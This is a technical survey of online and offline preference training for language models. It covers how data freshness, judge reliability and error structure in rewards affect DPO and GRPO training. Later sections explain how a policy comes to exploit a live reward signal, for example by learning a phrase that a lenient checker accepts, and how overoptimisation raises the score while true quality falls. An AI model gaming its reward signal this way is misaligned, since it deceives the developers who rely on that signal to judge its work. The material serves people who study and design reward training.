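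Semi-online training saves time because the copy of the model can answer all the prompts for the next interval in parallel. The feedback source still has to judge every new answer, so the number of verdicts doesn't fall. The method helps most when generating answers is the bottleneck, and much less when verdicts are expensive.

The two live sources, Math-Verify and Athene-RM-8B, differed in reliability. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems from the mathematics data, so most of the remaining problems had final answers that Math-Verify could compare. Athene-RM-8B tended to score longer answers higher, and the policy's answers grew longer in online and semi-online training. To limit this effect, the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each policy to keep.

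Training on the reward model alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed the two tasks and used each source for its own kind of prompt, the policy scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Training on a live source can therefore improve the answers it judges while making the policy worse at something else, and adding a second source can prevent this.

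In another experiment on mathematics, refreshing the training data only occasionally was not enough. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem and is trained to imitate only those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. When it wrote new solutions at every step, its answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When it instead wrote them in seven large batches, each covering as many problems as 50 of those steps, its answers became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

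Both versions got their feedback from the same test of correctness and length, so a less reliable source can't explain the difference. The loss might explain it, because imitation training uses no rejected answers and this task requires a large change in how the policy writes. Fifty steps is a shorter interval than the 100 updates at which DPO still worked, so the DPO result doesn't give a safe interval for other methods.

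Lanchantin and colleagues tested GRPO only with fully online training because they considered its theoretical basis unclear when the answers come from an older version of the policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a variant designed to learn from much older answers. It generates answers in only four stages over 4,096 updates, or once every 1,024 updates. The hardware therefore switches less often between generation and training, which frees memory and speeds up generation. As in semi-online DPO, the total number of answers to judge stays the same.

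### When static data works better

The policy's own answers are not always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO for two rounds. In each round they used either static answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or new answers from the policy. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, labelled both kinds. The table shows how much each round changed the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, in percentage points. The last column gives the result of their proposed test for choosing between the two kinds of data.

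| Model at the start of the round | Static answers | On-policy answers | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 after a static round | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 after an on-policy round | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr after a static round | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr after an on-policy round | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
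| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 after a static round | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Phi-2 after an on-policy round | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |

In the first round, on-policy data (the model's own answers) was about three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round on static data, Zephyr also learned more from on-policy data than from static data. It reached a win rate of 33.3% with static data followed by on-policy data, but only 19.2% with two on-policy rounds.

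Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy seldom writes answers that the judge rates highly, so it learns little from comparisons between its own answers. It learns more about what the judge prefers from varied answers from other sources. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, the policy can already write good answers and benefits more from comparisons between high-quality ones.

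To separate the effect of answer quality from the effect of which model wrote the answers, one experiment trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. In the first round, this raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, less than half the gain from static data. After a round on static data, it raised the win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static data. This fits the two-stage account, but quality doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because training on Zephyr's own answers at that stage raised its win rate by 12.5 points, even though Llama-3 had a higher win rate than Zephyr (24.6% against 20.8%).

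The test for the boundary between the stages starts from an ideal distribution over answers, $\pi_G$, that would reproduce the judge's true preferences:

$$P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Here $P^*$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, and the ideal policy $\pi_G$ gives better answers higher probability. Sun and colleagues test whether the policy or the source of the static data is closer to $\pi_G$ by checking how often each ranks pairs of answers in the same order as the judge. They assume that each gives higher probability to its own answers than to the other's, so the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's answer.

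For each prompt, the test uses PairRM to compare each of two policy answers with each of two static ones, making four comparisons. If the policy's answers win more than half of all comparisons, the test selects on-policy data. Zephyr's initial score was 0.40, meaning its answers won 40% of comparisons, so the test selects static data. Developers can run the test before training by generating one batch of answers and comparing them with the static ones.

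The test predicted the better kind of data in eight of the nine cases in the table. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the score of 0.58 favoured on-policy data but static data improved the model more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons with the static ones in a separate evaluation that corrected for length. The test can therefore be wrong when its judge overrates the policy's answers. It also doesn't measure the variety of the answers, which is central to Sun and colleagues' account of the first stage.

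SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, failed more seriously. After a static round, Llama-3 had a test score of 0.66, but a round of on-policy training then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The same sequence worked well with DPO, so the loss also affects whether on-policy data is safe to use.

In all these experiments, Sun and colleagues treat PairRM's choices as the true preferences. The AlpacaEval scores come from a different judge, so a poor result could reflect disagreement between the two judges or poor training data. But PairRM labels both kinds of data, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the reversal between Llama-3 and Zephyr.

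A model's own answers can also be more useful when a reward model labels them only once than when it labels new ones during training. In *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), the language model EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained the language model on the resulting pairs. This raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points. An online version with the same reward model, but only 16 answers per prompt, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score.

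The reward model picked the better of two answers 88.2% of the time on a test in 23 languages. *CroCo* attributes the weaker online result to training that amplified the reward model's biases, but calls the result suggestive. The difference is small and comes from a single language, and the online version had fewer answers to choose from.

### Does the gap depend on model size?

Larger models don't consistently benefit more or less from online training than smaller ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, an online method, did slightly worse than the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. On a model with 1.5 billion, training with GRPO led to 58.0% of the problems being solved, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning on example solutions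 and about 50% for DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct solutions for training to build on.

These gains did not extend to other kinds of reasoning. The methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but less than half a point apart on three tests of general reasoning, so online training was worthwhile only for the kind of problem the policy was trained on.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found the opposite trend in *Aletheia*, which trains models to pick the correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. On-policy training mattered most for 1.5-billion-parameter models and less for those with 7 and 14 billion. At 14 billion, offline DPO was competitive with GRPO and cost 5.2 times less. GRPO still did best when the programs came from stronger models than those used in training, or contained changes meant to mislead the model.

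Venkatkrishna and colleagues got their feedback by running each program on about 25 tests. They used only problems whose tests correctly classified more than 90% of users' correct programs and more than 90% of their incorrect ones. Even with feedback this reliable, training the larger models on a fixed dataset labelled by the same source worked nearly as well as training them live.

Both of these opposite trends could be real. A very weak model writes too few good answers to learn from, while a strong one may need little more than a good fixed dataset. But the two studies cover different tasks and model sizes, and parameter count is only a rough guide to ability. For example, under Sun and colleagues' test, Pythia-6.9B stayed in the first stage throughout, while Zephyr, which is about the same size, moved to the second stage after one round of training on static data.

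### What happens when the judge gets worse

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons overlooked the quality of the reward model. Tang and colleagues had found that a policy's accuracy at classifying pairs doesn't predict how well it writes, but that finding doesn't show whether a more accurate live judge would produce a better policy.

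To study the judge's role, Zhang, Zhou and Cai relabelled Anthropic's preference data with a gold reward model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy in three ways. The first was offline DPO. The second was three rounds of DPO, in which a reward model trained on the same data picked the best and worst of the policy's new answers. The third was their own method, DP3O, which also trains a reward model but uses it only to label the fixed pairs. The reward model gives the probability that one answer is better, and the policy learns from a mixture of these probabilities and the original labels.

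They then repeated the experiment with 30% and 45% of the preferences reversed at random. The table gives each policy's win rate according to the gold model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Reversed preferences | Offline DPO | DPO in three rounds | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
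| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

With clean labels, training in rounds performed best but took 2.67 hours, compared with 1.55 for DP3O and 0.92 for offline DPO. With 30% of preferences reversed, training in rounds still beat offline DPO but did worse than DP3O. In that case, using the reward model only as a labeller was both faster and more effective than querying it on new answers.

At a 45% reversal rate, training in rounds made the policy much worse than the starting model, and the win rate fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the collapse to this method's reliance on the reward model's hard choices, which record a win even when it scores the two answers almost equally. Offline DPO still slightly improved the policy's average gold reward. The reversals were random, but the reward model trained on them gave the policy a consistent target.

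## Random and systematic errors in feedback

Zhang, Zhou and Cai reversed preferences at random, but most feedback sources do not make mistakes so evenly. Some accept too many bad answers, some reject too many good ones, and some make mistakes that follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions to hard problems, and 10 of them are correct. Each checker in the table gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100.

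| Checker | Solutions it accepts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | None | 0% | 100% |
| Lenient at random | All 10 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, with no pattern | 11% | 0% |
| Lenient towards a phrase | All 10 correct ones and the 10 wrong ones that end "I have checked this result" | 11% | 0% |

A source's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. If 90% of a policy's answers are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Two other checkers can have identical error rates even though one errs at random and the other accepts wrong answers that end with a particular phrase. The policy can learn to end every answer with that phrase, and the second checker will then accept every wrong answer.

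An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the prompt or answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) takes this distinction from controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues and applies it to 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.

The direction of a source's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most often these had been rejected because they differed from the reference answer in language, format or notation. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs,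 because a test suite can leave cases out. AI judges also tend to accept too much.

### How errors change the speed and direction of live training

A short calculation shows how random errors affect a policy trained with GRPO. Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, $f_-$ the false-negative rate, and $c$ equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The source gives a reward $r$ of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. The average reward is therefore $1-f_-$ for a correct answer and $f_+$ for a wrong one, or in one line:

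$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=f_+ + J\,c,\qquad J=1-f_+-f_-$$

If the policy answers correctly with probability $a$, the average reward over all its answers is $q=f_++Ja$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so $f_+$ cancels and $J(c-a)$ remains. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sigma_r=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for rewards of 0 and 1. In a large group, an answer's average advantage is therefore

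$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid c]\approx\frac{J\,(c-a)}{\sigma_r}$$

The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is $J/\sigma_r$, where $J$ is Youden's index, a measure of how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. The index is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this gap through training. Let $w=1-a$ be the probability of a wrong answer. Each update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to $w(1-w)$ times the gap, and a change in the log-odds moves the probability by a further factor of $w(1-w)$. In the simplest version of their model, with learning rate $\eta$, this gives

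$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether training improves the policy. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When it is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average advantage, and the policy drifts only by chance. When it is negative, the source accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse. The last two factors explain why the policy learns little from a problem it nearly always solves or nearly always fails, whatever the source.

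The table compares training on a perfect source with training on a source that has a 20% rate of each kind of error, so $J=0.6$.

| Policy's correct answers | Speed relative to a perfect source | Correct answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 54% | 57% |
| 5% | 31% | 17% |

The source is 80% accurate in every row, but it slows training much more when correct answers are rare. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight solutions were correct. Each correct one had an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. At the same success rate, this source reduces the average advantages to about 0.94 and −0.31. Even in the last row, where five out of six accepted answers are wrong, training moves in the right direction because the source accepts a correct answer four times as often as a wrong one.

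Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final result, as long as $J$ is positive and training lasts long enough. With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the reference model is right 25% of the time and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy is right 71% of the time with a perfect source ($J=1$) but only 53% with $J=0.6$, and further training can't remove this difference. With $\beta=0.1$, both figures exceed 99%. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance between reward and penalty for GRPO, where the penalty also prevents a complete collapse when $J$ is negative.

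### Tests with randomly flipped rewards

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They ran each program on unit tests, treated the results as ground truth and flipped them at chosen rates. Each run made 1,410 updates without a KL penalty, and each figure in the table is an average of five runs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

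| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy was higher when $J$ was higher, and it hardly changed when $J$ was zero. The runs were too short to show whether policies trained on noisy rewards would eventually catch up with the one trained on clean rewards.

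False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$ of 0.3. The measured gain was 1.8 points with 70% false positives and 3.2 points with 70% false negatives, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards. The formula predicts this difference because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma_r$. At the starting accuracy, rewards vary more with false positives than with false negatives, so the advantages are smaller. Training should therefore begin at about 23% of its speed with clean rewards in the false-positive run, and at 52% in the false-negative run. Rad and colleagues instead point to the formula's predictions for late training, when the error rate falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them. But those predictions favour the run with false positives, so they can't explain why it did worse.

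The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is surprisingly severe for a signal that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that some programs grew past the length limit and automatically received zero reward, which would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

Larger models can sometimes learn despite a great deal of random error. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, reversed the rewards of every answer to a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, so that $J$ averages 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without reversals. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive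 $J$ therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will improve.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In another experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues reversed every reward in up to 15% of groups, which lowered validation reward by less than 2 points. Reversing the rewards of only 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because a group with identical rewards still has identical rewards after all of them are reversed, so it produces no policy update. If each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of having its reward reversed, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers contain at least one reversal, and nearly all of those groups reinforce some wrong answers over others.

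Random errors can do more harm under other training settings. When El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They had also left out the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Results on Qwen models may exaggerate how well reinforcement learning tolerates errors. Random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already memorized part of the benchmark. Given 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi's survey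 includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model.

### Wrong reference answers

A checker's mistakes on different answers are usually not independent. Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Lv and colleagues' random reversals are a poor model of rule-based checkers, because such checkers give the same answer the same verdict every time. If the reference solution to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts every answer that repeats the mistake, so $J$ is zero or negative for that problem.

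Earlier work trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own errors, and found little harm. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these references and found that eight were correct. They removed the correct references, 16.4% of the dataset, using GPT-5 Pro, another AI judge and manual checks. This left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

Training on these problems gave scores lower than training on correct references did, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. The policy did no better than one rewarded for any answer in the right format. Yet during training it received about two and a half times as much reward as the policy trained on correct references, because it already tended to make the mistakes that the checker rewarded.

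The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five benchmarks. At moderate rates, these losses are not much larger than the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues' Qwen model lost with 40% of questions reversed. More importantly, known remedies for random errors did not help here. Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO with 50% of references wrong, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct references. One version, which adjusts the rewards using the source's error rates, failed even with the true rates because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

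Using random whole numbers as references lowered the policy's accuracy even more, leaving it 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting value. A checker with such references rejects almost everything, so $J$ is close to zero and the simple theory predicts almost no change.

Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version than on the corrected one. The high error rate makes this a demanding test, but the results show that the problem also occurs with large models and real mistakes.

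### Correcting random flips in a fixed dataset

In a preference dataset, an error is a flipped label, which marks the worse answer as the preferred one. Random flips can be corrected if developers know the flip rate, $\varepsilon$. Let $m=\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]$ be the policy's margin in favour of the labelled winner, the quantity inside the DPO loss. Without flips, the policy gives the label a probability of $\sigma(m)$. With flips, the label can be a correct record of one preference or a reversed record of the opposite one:

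$$P(\text{label})=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)$$

The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $J$ when both of a source's error rates are $\varepsilon$. If a source flips 20% of its labels at random, an answer that should win 88% of comparisons wins 73%. Random flips therefore weaken every preference but don't reverse any as long as the flip rate is below one half.

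The corrected DPO loss uses this probability in place of $\sigma(m)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big)\Big]$$

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the corrected loss as the exact likelihood for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. The correction mainly affects labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At a margin of −4, plain DPO pushes the margin up with a force of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, while the corrected loss with $\varepsilon=0.2$ pushes with a force of only 0.05, because the label is more likely to be a flip.

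Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the average loss instead. It chooses a loss that, averaged over possible flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Writing $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, that condition gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}\right]$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the loss for the recorded label has a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Both weights grow without limit in magnitude as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, so chance variation in the data has a larger effect. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is simpler and trains the policy to give each recorded label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of near certainty.

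Luo and colleagues compared several methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 preferences from UltraFeedback. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each policy's answers to those of a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
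| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO used the flip rate to recover part of the loss, while cDPO did worse than no correction. The last two methods, of which RW-DPO is Luo and colleagues' own, don't need the rate. They use the policy's own margins to adjust how much they rely on each label. Neither did worse as flips increased, but both also beat plain DPO with no added flips, so part of their advantage must come from something other than correcting for those flips.

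These methods can't reliably identify which labels were flipped. At most half of the labels that RW-DPO marked as suspect were actually flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable with one label per comparison. Suppose raters prefer one answer 73% of the time, and a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even someone who knew the true preferences would misclassify the label 27% of the time, because a surprising label may record a minority opinion rather than a flip.

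An earlier method, Dr. DPO, also works without a known flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed it to give more weight to pairs whose labels are already probable under the policy. At its default setting, a label with a 90% probability counts nine times as much as one with a 10% probability. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO.

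### Flips that depend on length

Dr. DPO's weighting can do harm when label flips follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the same model on the same data, but in some runs they chose which labels to flip by answer length, so that the flipped labels favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often each policy ranked held-out pairs correctly. Their method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margins shrink most when the policy's parameters change slightly.

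| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
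| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

At a flip rate of 10%, random flips lowered plain DPO's accuracy by one point, while length-dependent flips lowered it by 11.6. Dr. DPO was robust to 10% of either kind, but with 20% or more length-dependent flips it did worse than plain DPO and ranked most pairs the wrong way round. This is probably because the policy first learns to favour shorter answers and then assigns low probability to correct labels that favour longer ones, so Dr. DPO gives those labels less weight. GAPO was more robust than Dr. DPO, but at 40% it was no more accurate than plain DPO and only slightly better than guessing.

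Knowing the exact flip rate doesn't solve this problem either. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend on several features of an answer and measured the angle between the true combination of features and the one each method learned. The angle was about 22 degrees for both DPO and rDPO when flips were random, and about 34 degrees for both when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. rDPO's correction restored some of the preference strength lost to flips, but it did not bring the learned combination of features closer to the true one.

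### Error structure and error rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy when training is short or includes a KL penalty. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) similarly found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of similar accuracy when used in training.

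Some systematic errors don't lead to collapse because they give the policy nothing to exploit. In one study in the survey, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests did not grow over 800 updates. In another study, correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the policy's final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The false negatives had withheld reward from good answers without giving the policy a new way to earn reward.

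The survey's conclusion is based mainly on mathematics and programming tasks, and several of its central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi also warn that most published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, whereas a live source judges a changing policy. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a model that checked answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The false-positive rate for strong models was therefore 83%, at which any false-negative rate above 17% makes $J$ negative.

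## How a policy comes to exploit a live signal

When developers query a source live, its verdicts shape the answers that it judges next. A mistake can then reinforce itself:

1. The policy writes a flawed answer, at first by chance.
2. The source accepts it.
3. The update makes that answer, and others like it, more probable.
4. The policy writes more of them, and the source accepts more of them.

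A policy can come to exploit a live source if it occasionally produces answers with a certain flaw and those answers get better verdicts than its others. It needs no information about the source. Under GRPO, the flaw spreads if the source accepts answers with the flaw more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. If a judge accepts 60% of answers with the flaw, training will reinforce the flaw while the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but not once it accepts 70%.

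A common flaw also grows faster than a rare one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a rule for two answers to the same prompt that the source always accepts. In a simple model where training on one prompt doesn't affect others, their relative probability changes in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\;\propto\;(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two answers, and $V$ is the share of all answers that the source accepts. If the policy gives an accepted wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, training makes the wrong answer even more likely relative to the correct one, although both earn the same reward. The exact solution of the RLHF objective would keep their ratio at three to one, but training moves in small steps and may not reach that solution.

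The fourth step doesn't happen with a fixed dataset, because its answers don't change in response to the verdicts. The policy can still learn the flaw in training, as it did with the length-dependent label flips, but no new verdicts reinforce it.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Standard RLHF contains this loop because a reward model scores the policy's new answers. The usual result is overoptimisation, the stage at which the training score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000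 of those pairs.

Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but has it write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality followed a different curve for each:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

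$R$ is the gain in the gold model's score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The fitted coefficients $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe the initial gain and the later loss. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The gain is gone at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

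Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, so quality peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the score were instead just the true quality plus independent noise, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing answers that scored well by chance. That would make the gains smaller but, for well-behaved noise, never turn them into losses.

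Later work has extended these curves and qualified some of the findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly

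$$\Delta\lesssim\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality. Beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful divergence by only about 2.3. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak quality grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

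In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) replaced the reward model in online DPO with AI judges that evaluated stories live. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight comparisons, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak quality. The gold model used to measure quality was also a verdict-only judge, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges, and a small check with another model was inconclusive.

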